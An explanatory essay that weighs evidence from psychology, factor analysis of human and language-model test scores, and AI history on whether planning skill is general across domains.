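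A language model has no equivalent of the genomic bottleneck. Training adjusts the weights directly, and every copy of the finished model keeps everything they store. So training puts less pressure on the model to become a good learner, and the model may do well by storing many narrow skills. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this matters. He expected a theorem prover to generalise more slowly if its makers used a shallow network and imposed nothing like the genomic bottleneck.

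Another reader doubted that the size of the genome limits how much useful knowledge it can store. Most human DNA has no known function, so there seems to be plenty of room for more if storing it were beneficial. Someone replied that useful DNA has to be maintained, because mutations damage it in every generation and selection has to remove the damage. Useless DNA needs no such upkeep. We therefore can't infer from the amount of spare DNA whether evolution could have stored and maintained more knowledge.

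The same critic also argued that gradient descent favours compact solutions even without a bottleneck. Suppose a network has ten on-off switches. One solution needs three particular switches set correctly, so the other seven can be set in any of 2⁷ = 128 ways. A second solution needs eight set correctly, which leaves only 2² = 4 ways to set the rest. A random search is 32 times as likely to find the first solution. Real networks have billions of adjustable weights, and solutions that leave more of them free should be easier to find. Like the savings from a shared planner, though, this bias favours shared machinery only for the tasks the network is trained on.

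### Learning across generations and learning in training

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, made a more basic objection in 2023. He argued that people who compare evolution with AI training often mix up different levels of learning:

| Role | In a person | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Storing what has been learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
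| Using it in the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activity in the network |

Evolution acts on the genome, while gradient descent acts on the weights. Pope therefore compares the change from ancient to modern life to training a fresh copy of a system on new data, rather than to putting an already trained system in a new situation. A child born in Houston today starts with roughly the same genome as a forager's child 50,000 years ago, but spends twenty years in a different environment, learning to read, do sums and eventually design engines.

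Pope was mainly criticising predictions about what AI systems will want, but the objection applies equally to their abilities. No individual forager became a rocket engineer by transferring her skill at finding food. Our history shows that one learning process works in many domains when people train separately in each, as on the same-method reading. It gives no direct evidence that a system trained in one domain will do well in another. Pope thinks the human learning process is fairly general, and compares it with the transformer, a network design invented for language that also learns to recognise images and process audio with few changes.

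The comparison with evolution is closer in one respect than Pope's objection suggests. A language model can learn some new tasks from instructions and examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Gradient descent, like evolution, has therefore produced something that can itself learn. How well a model learns this way might depend on how varied its training was, just as a species that always met the same conditions would gain little from flexible learning.

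Human evolution also produced practical skills first, because our ancestors had to deal with weather, animals, tools, rivals and children. Mathematics came later as a by-product. This is the reverse of the order that worries Yudkowsky. Ngo's suggestion that an AI could be much better at research than at seizing power is based on this history.

Skills may carry over from a varied life to mathematics without carrying over in the other direction. Someone who has run a farm has dealt with accounts, machinery and difficult neighbours, and could probably learn to keep the books for a shop. A bookkeeper who has only done office work would find it much harder to run the farm.

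## Do people who learn to plan in one domain plan better in others?

Psychologists can test directly whether running a farm makes someone a better bookkeeper by training people at one activity and testing them at another. These experiments are the closest human test of the claim that skill at steering outcomes is general, because an AI system gains its skills through training, much as a person learns chess. But someone who starts chess lessons has already spent years planning things like meals and journeys, whereas engineers can train an AI system from random weights.

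### Shared elements

Schools once taught Latin and geometry partly to strengthen the mind in general. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth used a much simpler task to test whether practice at one thing improves performance on others. People guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. After a thousand or more guesses, they estimated the areas of other shapes. All but one had improved less on shapes unlike the rectangles than on shapes like them, and some did not improve on the tests at all.

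Skill was uneven even within the practised range. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 but 3.1 for an area of 42. Thorndike and Woodworth calculated that chance was unlikely to explain all such jumps. They concluded that practice at one task improves another only where the two share "identical elements". The one exception had learned to correct for a tendency to guess too low, which was useful for every shape.

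The predictions of Thorndike's theory depend on what counts as an element. The writer Scott Young argues that Thorndike was wrong to look only for superficial features, because two tasks that look different can share an idea, just as three times three is the same calculation whether it is spoken or written. If abstract elements count, the theory no longer supports the view that planning skill is specific to a domain, because setting subgoals could be an element that every planning task shares.

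Thorndike and Woodworth also pointed out that their experiments measured how well people did at a second task, not how quickly they could learn it. Practice might produce no direct transfer, leaving the second ability no better, and still make that ability easier to acquire. A great deal of later research has the same gap.

### What chess masters see

Chess requires a lot of planning, but chess masters may not be unusually good at planning in general. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players and look about as far ahead, but spend their time on good moves.

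Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, looked for the source of this difference in what players notice. A master, a good amateur and a beginner each looked for five seconds at positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, and then rebuilt them from memory. On average the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Simon (1973) puts the number of pieces that players of any level recalled from random positions at three or four. (In later experiments strong players generally kept a small advantage even on random positions.)

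Chase and Simon inferred that the chess master saw the board in "chunks", familiar groups of four or five pieces, and that his memory was otherwise no better than anyone else's. Someone who can hold five chunks in mind can remember more than 20 pieces. The chunks also suggest moves, which would explain why masters waste so little time on bad ones. A master still looks ahead, and each position he imagines brings further patterns to mind. But most of the skill seems to lie in a store of patterns that would be useless for planning a budget.

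This explains why chess skill might not carry over to other domains, but it doesn't show that the skill is limited to chess. The experiment tested the memory of one player at each level, and it gave the master no planning task outside chess.

### Lessons in chess, music and memory

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of general mental ability, according to *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017). Either chess improves general mental ability, or people who already score high are more likely to take it up and do well at it. To find out which, researchers have to give chess lessons to some people and not to others.

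Sala and Gobet combined many such experiments on children and young adolescents. They expressed the benefit in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.34 would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The results depended a good deal on what the control group did. A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active one does some other new activity, so those children also have the excitement of something new and may also expect to improve.

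| Training | Tested on | Effect against passive controls | Effect against active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Thinking skills and schoolwork | 0.34 (all studies together) | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | Thinking skills and schoolwork | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | Thinking skills and schoolwork | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory | Other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Memory practice made children better at similar memory tasks, whichever comparison group the researchers used. The apparent benefits for reasoning, mathematics and reading mostly disappeared when the comparison group also had something interesting to do.

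Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined results for adults and older people too, and added video games and exercise games. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12. It fell to 0.00 when they kept only experiments with active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish successes. The differences between kinds of training were no larger than expected by chance. Only three of the groups with active controls had learned chess, so the result for chess alone is uncertain. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, a later review, draws the same conclusion about cognitive training and performance in sport.

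Gobet and Sala argue that if the true average effect of training is zero, some people can gain only if the training harms others, which nobody has a good reason to expect. If a fifth of the trainees gained half a standard deviation and the rest gained nothing, the average would be above zero, at 0.10 standard deviations.

Not everyone accepts their figures. A team led by Au found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups. Gobet and Sala reply that Au's team mixed near with far transfer and combined reviews that counted some of the same experiments. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of Gobet and Sala's data on music, criticizes them on similar grounds. It argues that they left near-transfer results out of one set of studies but not the other, and that correcting this produces a significant effect of music. Some kinds of training may therefore still have small benefits,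 but large ones are hard to reconcile with either side's numbers.

Most of these programmes trained memory, attention or a musical instrument, and only chess comes close to training in planning. One experiment trained planning directly. *Comparison of Cognitive Change after Working Memory Training and Logic and Planning* reports on 97 healthy people aged 65 or over, who practised logic and planning tasks, practised working-memory tasks, or did no training. Those who trained improved only at the tasks they had practised. The researchers had expected practice in logic and planning to improve fluid intelligence too, because they thought the two were closely related. This is the training research's most direct evidence against the generalist, but it comes from one fairly small group of older people.

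### The general and the tumour

People can also fail to use something they have learned and still remember. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, showed this with a puzzle about radiation. A patient has a tumour that surgeons can't remove. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about one student in ten thought of it unaided.

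Other students first memorised three stories. In one of them, a general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on the roads to it will explode if a large force passes over them. He divides his army into small groups, which arrive along different roads at the same time. When the experimenters mentioned that one of the stories might help with the radiation problem, 11 of 12 students (92%) solved it. Without this hint, 3 of 15 (20%) did, and probably only one of them had used the story. The two groups remembered the story equally well.

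The gap was smaller when students memorised only the story about the general. Of these students, 43% solved the problem without a hint, and a total of 76% had solved it after the hint. Pedone and colleagues (2001) summarise these and later experiments by Gick and Holyoak as finding that about 10% of people solved the problem with no story, 30% with a story, and a further 50% after a hint.

In another version, students had to work out for themselves how the general could take the fortress. Of the 22 who thought of dividing the army, nine (41%) went on to solve the radiation problem, compared with three of the 23 who hadn't. All the students knew that the first problem might help with the second. When the experimenters supplied the general's plan in writing, 76% succeeded. So most students who came up with the plan themselves in one domain failed to make the corresponding plan in another a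 few minutes later.

The hint contained nothing about armies, rays or how the two problems matched, yet students could match them once they knew there was a match to find. So they had a plan they could use in a new domain but mostly didn't notice this without the hint. This is a serious obstacle to direct transfer in everyday life, where nobody gives the hint and there are far more than three stories to choose from.

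### Training that does carry over

Transfer looks much stronger when people learn a general rule explicitly. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) gave adults and high-school students a short lesson on the law of large numbers, the principle that a large random sample is a better guide than a small one. In one test problem, a man plays two slot machines for a few minutes a day and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which is better. A good answer points out that the old man has seen many more results.

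People who had no lesson used statistical reasoning in 42% of their answers. A written explanation with a demonstration, drawing coloured gumballs from an urn, raised this to 56%. Three worked examples raised it to 54%, and the two together raised it to 64%. The quality of the reasoning improved too. The worked examples were all about measurable things, such as sports results, but they helped just as much with questions of taste, such as which college a student would like.

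The trained groups also read that the law might help with many of the problems, a hint like the one in the radiation experiment. The hint can't explain all of the improvement, since people given only a one-sentence definition and a brief example did hardly better than those given nothing (44%). Another experiment suggested that a statistics course can help even when the test comes in a completely different setting.

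People again found it harder to notice when a rule applied than to apply it. Across all the groups, they reasoned statistically on 75% of problems where chance was obviously involved, but on only 33% of those about personal impressions. When they did reason statistically, they did it about equally well on both kinds of problem.

In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found that years of graduate training in psychology and medicine had large effects on how people reason about everyday events. Ordinary schooling seems to matter too. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year of education raises intelligence-test scores by roughly one to five points (0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations). They included studies of people who stayed in school longer because the law changed, which makes it less likely that the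 scores rose only because brighter pupils chose to stay.

The conditional view would predict a gain from a year of school, which gives a child much more practice than a course of chess lessons, across many more subjects. But schools also teach vocabulary, arithmetic and how to sit a test, which directly raise intelligence test scores, so the gain may not come from better general planning. Fong and colleagues' lesson likewise taught a single rule that fitted nearly every test problem, and Thorndike could have called that rule an identical element.

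### An ability that practice no longer improves

Chess lessons and planning exercises generally don't produce clear gains in other domains, as they should if planning skill transferred directly. This evidence counts less against the idea that planning skill helps people learn new domains faster. Being able to read helps an adult learn law, gardening and almost everything else, even though reading one more cookbook doesn't make her a better reader. People may likewise have a general planning ability that they acquired early and that further practice in one field no longer improves.

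Sala and Gobet's findings are compatible with the idea that everyday life has already trained a general planning skill, so practice in one more domain adds little. General mental ability predicts success in chess, music, school and work, even though training in chess or music doesn't reliably raise it. But they chose to study children because children's abilities are still developing and should be easier to improve. This makes the explanation less convincing, though even a seven-year-old has had years of practice at pursuing goals.

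Researchers could test for faster learning by teaching one group a subject that requires a lot of planning, such as scheduling building work, and another group an equally demanding subject that requires little, such as identifying birds. Both groups would then start a third subject that was new to everyone. If the schedulers did better on the first day, that would favour direct transfer. If both groups started at the same level but the schedulers reached a set standard sooner, say in 60 hours rather than the other group's 80, that would favour faster learning.

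Finding no difference between the groups would be harder to interpret. It could mean that planning skill stays in the field where people learn it, or that both groups already had as much general planning ability as they would ever have. To tell which, researchers would have to test whether the same people learn fastest in several unrelated subjects when nobody starts with more knowledge. They should if planning ability is general, although other general traits, such as patience, could produce the same pattern. Better evidence would come from patients with damage to the brain's multiple-demand network. If they learned every new subject more slowly than other patients did, especially subjects that required planning, that would be hard to explain if planning skill were specific to each field.

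## Do correlated test scores reveal a common ability?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics and mathematics with how well they could tell musical notes apart, and found that all the scores correlated positively. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have since found it in many populations and with many kinds of test.

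A generalist can explain correlated scores by supposing that planning uses the same operations in every domain, so people who perform those operations well do better at anything that needs planning. Yudkowsky cited the common factor behind human abilities in his debate with Hanson about how suddenly AI might advance. Hanson reports on Overcoming Bias that it came first in Yudkowsky's list of reasons to think that powerful insights into the general design of minds remain undiscovered. Across language models, scores on different tests now also correlate positively, and more strongly than they do across people.

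### From a table of correlations to one factor

Spearman proposed that every test score depends partly on one general ability, which he called *g*, and partly on something specific to that test. A test's correlation with *g* is its loading. If Spearman was right, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose three tests correlate like this (the numbers are invented):

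| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

Vocabulary's loading is then √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56), or 0.9, and the same calculation gives 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for puzzles. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that *g* accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, or about 65% on average. Three tests are too few to check the theory, because some set of loadings fits almost any table like this one. A fourth test provides a check. If its loading is 0.6, it should correlate at 0.54 with vocabulary, 0.48 with arithmetic and 0.42 with puzzles.

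Many researchers use a related method, principal component analysis. Its first component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. If *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, this component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k* of the total variance. That is 46% for ten tests that correlate at 0.4. But it would be 10% for ten unrelated tests and 25% for four unrelated tests, so the percentage means little without the number of tests. To decide whether a factor is real, researchers usually compare it with factors computed from random numbers.

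Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that, in people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in test scores. He also cites evidence that general factors from quite different sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95. The factor is therefore not an accident of which tests psychologists chose, but this doesn't establish that it is an ability.

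### Thomson's many small abilities

Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that a positive manifold can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has *n* small abilities that are all independent of each other. Each test draws on a random selection of them, and a person's score is the sum of her levels in the selected abilities. Let one test draw on a fraction *p* of the abilities and another on a fraction *q*. If every ability has a variance of 1, the variances of the two tests are *np* and *nq*. On average they share *npq* abilities, and only the shared ones make the scores vary together, so their covariance is *npq*. The correlation between the tests is therefore

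*npq* / √(*np* × *nq*) = √(*pq*)

If there are 100 abilities and two tests each draw on a random half of them, about 25 of the 50 abilities each test uses are shared, and the scores correlate at 0.5. If one test draws on 80% of the abilities and the other on 20%, the scores correlate at 0.4.

Since √(*pq*) equals √*p* × √*q*, each of Thomson's correlations is a product of two loadings, just like Spearman's. The table above could come from one general ability, or from three tests that draw on 81%, 64% and 49% of a pool of small, unrelated abilities. A fourth test that drew on 36% of the pool would also pass Spearman's check, so the correlations alone can't show which theory is right.

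Thomson's model still allows some transfer. Practice that improved all 50 abilities used in one test would also improve the 25 it shares with the other test, as Thorndike's theory of identical elements predicts. But the amount of transfer would depend on how much the two tasks overlap, and mathematics and negotiation may not overlap much.

### Abilities that help each other grow

Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others to develop. A child with a large vocabulary, for example, can follow more of what her teacher says about fractions. Their model, which they call mutualism, borrows from the mathematics of animal populations. Ability *i* grows at the rate

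d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the current level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ is how fast it grows, and *K*ᵢ is the level it would reach by itself. *M*ᵢⱼ measures how much ability *j* helps ability *i*, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. The first term describes growth that slows near *K*ᵢ, and the second adds the help from the other abilities.

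Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ. Suppose the only two abilities are vocabulary and arithmetic, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.5. Ana's limits are 6 for vocabulary and 3 for arithmetic, and Ben's are 3 for both. Ana ends up at 10 in vocabulary and 8 in arithmetic, while Ben ends up at 6 in each. She is better at arithmetic than he is, even though they have the same limit for it. Among many children whose two limits are unrelated and equally variable, the final abilities correlate at 0.8. With a strength of 0.1, the correlation is only about 0.2.

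This theory fits the faster-learning reading, because it holds that skill in one domain makes others easier to learn, even though the child has no shared planner. But it also predicts that training one ability should eventually improve the rest, and experiments with chess, music and memory training found little sign of that. Defenders of mutualism could answer that the benefits take years to build up, while most of those courses were short.

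### Shared bottlenecks and Hanson's suggestions

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is closer to the idea of a shared steering ability. They argue that each test requires several mental processes, some specific to one kind of test and others, such as controlling attention and keeping a goal in mind, needed for many. A weakness in a widely needed process limits performance whatever the person's other strengths. Suppose a problem requires both attention and vocabulary, and a woman has a 60% chance of getting the attention part right and a 90% chance on the vocabulary part, so she succeeds 54% of the time. Perfect vocabulary would raise that only to 60%, but a 90% chance on the attention part would raise it to 81%.

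On this theory, *g* summarizes several processes, not a single one. A generalist could accept that, since steering needs operations such as holding a goal in mind, and the brain's multiple-demand network plausibly carries out such processes. But the theory also holds that performance on every test depends heavily on specific skills, so it fits the specialist's account of most competence equally well.

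Hanson gave three other explanations in reply to Yudkowsky. The first is assortative mating, the tendency of people to have children with partners like themselves. If successful musicians often marry successful mathematicians, their children will tend to inherit both talents, even if the talents are otherwise unrelated. The second is that being good at one task helps with others, much as in mutualism. The third is that people may differ in some chemical resource in the brain that all mental work uses. Hanson concluded that we have little reason to think people with high IQs have a feature of brain architecture that other people lack.

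If the common ability were a chemical resource, it would be general, but practising chess wouldn't give anyone more of it. That would explain why people's abilities correlate even though training one does so little for the others. It wouldn't give any reason to expect an AI system to gain a general skill by training on mathematics.

Correlations can also miss a general ability, because they reflect only differences between people. If everyone had an equally good planner, it would add the same amount to everyone's scores, and factor analysis would not find it. Similarly, engines don't explain differences in speed between cars with identical engines, even though every car needs its engine to move. A weak general factor therefore wouldn't refute the generalist's view, and a strong one wouldn't prove it.

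### One factor across language models

Researchers can apply the same methods to language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of problems) as a test. According to Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a 2023 study of 29 models found three factors, and a 2024 study of 591 models found an average correlation of 0.73 among 12 tests.

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models from late 2025. All 28 pairwise correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96 and averaging 0.82. For tests like Thomson's to correlate that strongly, each would have to draw on 82% of the pool of small abilities. On a set of five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance among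 19 models.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, compared 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how closely models' rankings on different benchmarks matched. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, though Epoch AI warns that some of these figures rest on very few models. The small gap between the two medians is consistent with a general ability.

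But a general factor computed from the usual benchmarks can miss an ability that those benchmarks don't test. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave models a visual version of Raven's matrices. Scores on it hardly correlated with the models' average on standard benchmarks (0.09). Among the six models that also had scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual patterns, the two scores correlated at 0.87.

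Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in scores that a general factor doesn't explain. In a varied set of newer benchmarks, including video games and computer-aided design, the first component, which is the general factor, accounted for about half the variance. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, which take many steps, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on programming agents.

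### Why the general factor may have weakened

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a fall in how closely the scores correlate, not in how good the models are. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance on his five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the next six months. He thinks the companies all took the same approach in the earlier period, training larger networks on more text, which improved everything at once. They then began to specialise in programming, long written reasoning, the use of tools such as code interpreters, or networks that use only some of their parts for each token.

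This explanation is plausible, but each period has only seven models. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the maximum on a test, their scores bunch together and chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, which alone would weaken the correlations. For models released after September 2024, Krakauer reports a further fall, to 64% on four benchmarks, and hints of a second factor separating deep reasoning from broad recall. But he had complete scores for only four of those models, which he acknowledges is too few for a statistical test.

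Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, with models gaining in one area partly at the expense of another. After he removed the factor, seven of the ten correlations among his five benchmarks turned negative, and their average was −0.24. But removing the factor nearly guarantees such an average, whether or not any trade-off exists. If five tests contribute equally to a factor, each model's remaining scores must add up to zero, so a model that is above the trend on one test has to be below it on others. The remaining correlations will then average −1/4. Their pattern is more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests at least two narrower groups of skills under the general factor.

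### What size and date explain

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Language models differ in "age" and size far more than the people in a typical psychological study. A newer model is usually trained with more computing power, more data and better methods, which can raise all its scores even if the skills have nothing in common.

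Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47% of the variance in school arithmetic scores and 72% in graduate science scores. If release date were the only reason the scores were correlated, their correlation would be √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58. After he removed the trend over time, the scores still correlated at 0.47, so release date doesn't fully explain the correlation.

Three other analyses make similar adjustments. Zhu analysed 12 benchmarks from a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard and, like Krakauer, adjusted for release date. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) adjusted scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks for the number of weights in each model. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity and adjusted for fluid reasoning.

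| Source | What it measures | Adjusted for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Variance on the first component | Release date | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Share of common variance on the first factor | Release date | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Average correlation between tasks | Model size | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| *AGC-Bench* | Variance on one creativity factor | Fluid reasoning | 81.5% | 76.8% |

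The positive manifold shrinks each time but survives. The creativity result is awkward for anyone who thinks the common ability is reasoning, since taking reasoning out made so little difference. (The reasoning score may have been too crude to remove all of it.)

The correlation that remains after the adjustments could still come from something other than a common ability. Two models released in the same month can differ in the quality of their training data, or in how much their makers spent on training. The adjustments may also remove too much. Zhu points out that the part of the scores that follows release date contains real progress. If companies had been building a slightly better general planner every year, adjusting for date would remove the evidence of that general ability.

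The number of factors also depends on how researchers treat the scores. In Kearns's first analysis, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and it partly tracked model size. The largest factor fell to 41% after he modeled size as an influence on capabilities and rescaled the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for flattening near the maximum. Rescaling alone gave nearly the same result, though Kearns presents the drop as the benefit of separating size from capability. The large factor in his first analysis therefore partly reflected the scale on which he had measured performance.

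A large sample doesn't necessarily solve these problems. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and found both a general factor and factors specific to each benchmark. It associates about 40% of the variance in scores with model size. It also warns that many entries are modified copies of a few original models, so counting each entry separately overstates the number of independent subjects.

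### Giving answers and getting things done

Most of these benchmarks test only whether a model can give the right answer, not whether it can bring about an outcome. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) classes two of Krakauer's benchmarks, the tests of general knowledge and school arithmetic, as measures of static reasoning, and reserves the word "agentic" for tasks that need many steps of interaction with an environment. A model can do well on static reasoning tests without ever having to detect that its plan has gone wrong.

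Final answers can mislead even as tests of reasoning. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked 24 models to write and repair logical proofs that a program could check step by step. OpenAI's o4-mini consistently ranked in the bottom half, although it had reportedly scored 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics contest that marks only the answers.

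The best reply from those who think the skill is general is that models' scores on practical tasks correlate with their scores on academic tests. Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or require a model to use tools over many steps. If such work needed a separate ability, those four should have formed a separate factor, but they correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another.

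Zhu then tried to predict each model's score on one of the four from its scores on the other 11 benchmarks. Three factors predicted slightly better than one, so a single general score leaves something out. The advantage showed up just as clearly for the academic benchmarks, so what the single score leaves out isn't specific to practical work. But one factor predicted better than three when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods. Neither result is firm, because Zhu had complete scores for only 96 model configurations, some of them the same model at different effort settings.

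Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, found an even closer link between answers and actions. They used short questions to predict how 14 models would do on four agentic benchmarks. Their predictions were off by less than four percentage points on average, and they picked the better of two models about 85% of the time. But they chose the questions from nearly 60,000 candidates, partly because scores on them tracked the agentic scores. A question can predict agentic scores without requiring agentic skill. Three of the four benchmarks were also about software, a domain in which companies train their models heavily.

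None of these studies tests whether the general factor covers the kind of steering that worries Yudkowsky, such as pursuing a goal for months while people try to prevent it.

### Between models and within one

A factor across models describes how the models differ, and a single model may not contain anything that corresponds to it. Among cars on sale, a high top speed, comfortable seats and a good radio tend to go together because expensive cars tend to have all three, but fitting a better radio doesn't make a car faster.

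Epoch AI calls the two possibilities the "deep" and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves them all. In the contingent world, many separate abilities each take separate work to improve, but companies pay for all of that work because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. That is fair, but a partly deep world, with one broad ability and some specialised training on top, would produce the same result.

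Krakauer thinks the strongest evidence that the factor isn't purely statistical is that it appears even among models released within a few months of each other. This rules out the passage of time as the only cause. But the correlation could still be contingent, because a company with a large budget can afford better training in every domain than a rival with a small one.

A general factor in machines also need not be the same as the one in people. Haznitrama and colleagues had people and models play a game that involves opening boxes to find hidden tokens, while avoiding reopening boxes that can't contain one. People found it hardest to remember where they had looked, and scored almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves. Several models had the full record and still scored near zero on the hardest version with pictures. Across the study's three kinds of test, only two of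 the ten models had difficulty in the same conditions as people. A person and a model can both have high general scores but use different processes to pursue a goal, and fail at different points.

To distinguish between the deep and contingent worlds, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark for some unusual skill and checking whether scores on it correlate with scores on other benchmarks. But outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual for it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a single model further in one domain and seeing which of its other scores change.

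## Has AI progressed through general methods or through domain knowledge?

AI researchers were arguing about whether competence comes from a general method or from knowledge of a field long before language models existed. The General Problem Solver of the late 1950s relied on a general method, but it never managed problems of realistic size, where a general rule such as "reduce the biggest difference" leaves too many paths to search. Since then, most researchers have shifted to favoring domain knowledge and then back to favoring general methods.

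### Knowledge as the source of power

Starting in 1965, Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and his colleagues built DENDRAL, a program that worked out a molecule's structure from the weights of its fragments. This was difficult because the same atoms can form many different structures. For example, 20 carbon atoms and 42 hydrogen atoms can join in 366,319 ways. DENDRAL used chemists' rules about how molecules break apart to exclude most of the candidate structures.

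MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It had about 500 rules. One used a bacterium's shape, its reaction to a stain and its ability to grow without oxygen as evidence of its species. The program worked backwards from a possible diagnosis to the facts that would support it, prompting the doctor for any that were missing. In a trial published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They found MYCIN's choice acceptable 65% of the time, while none of the Stanford faculty members in the trial did better than 62.5%.

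MYCIN's builders took out its medical rules and kept the part of the program that applied them, which they called EMYCIN. EMYCIN could do nothing without rules, but given new ones it could interpret lung function tests or advise engineers on structural analysis.

Feigenbaum and another AI researcher, Douglas Lenat, concluded that a program performs like an expert mainly because of what it knows about its domain, and that its method of reasoning matters much less. Lenat had also learned this from Eurisko, his program that searched for useful rules of thumb. According to Hanson on Overcoming Bias, Lenat decided that the main obstacle was a lack of "mental content", because the more one knows, the faster one can learn.

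But expert systems were brittle, meaning they failed badly just outside the cases their rules covered. Lenat joked that a program for skin diseases would diagnose a rusty car with measles. He thought the remedy was more knowledge, so in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand as statements a program could reason with. Two years later he estimated it would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. Cyc's owners now claim 25 million statements, a hundred times as many. Hanson, who admired the project, admitted in 2011 that it still didn't learn fast. Language models have since overtaken it without using any of its database.

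### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2019) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. He argued that building human knowledge into a program helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from a general method that can use more computing power. He named two such methods, search and learning.

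Chess is his first example. Many researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and were dismayed when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching very deeply. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did far more calculation. In computer vision, networks that learned from images replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

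An example with invented numbers shows why this might keep happening. Suppose hand-written knowledge improves a program as much as ten times the computing power would, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. If only a program without that knowledge can use the extra power, it catches up in less than seven years, and after twenty years it has 1,024 times its original computing power. The program with hand-written knowledge would keep its advantage if it could use the extra power equally well, but Sutton thinks such knowledge usually complicates a program in ways that prevent this.

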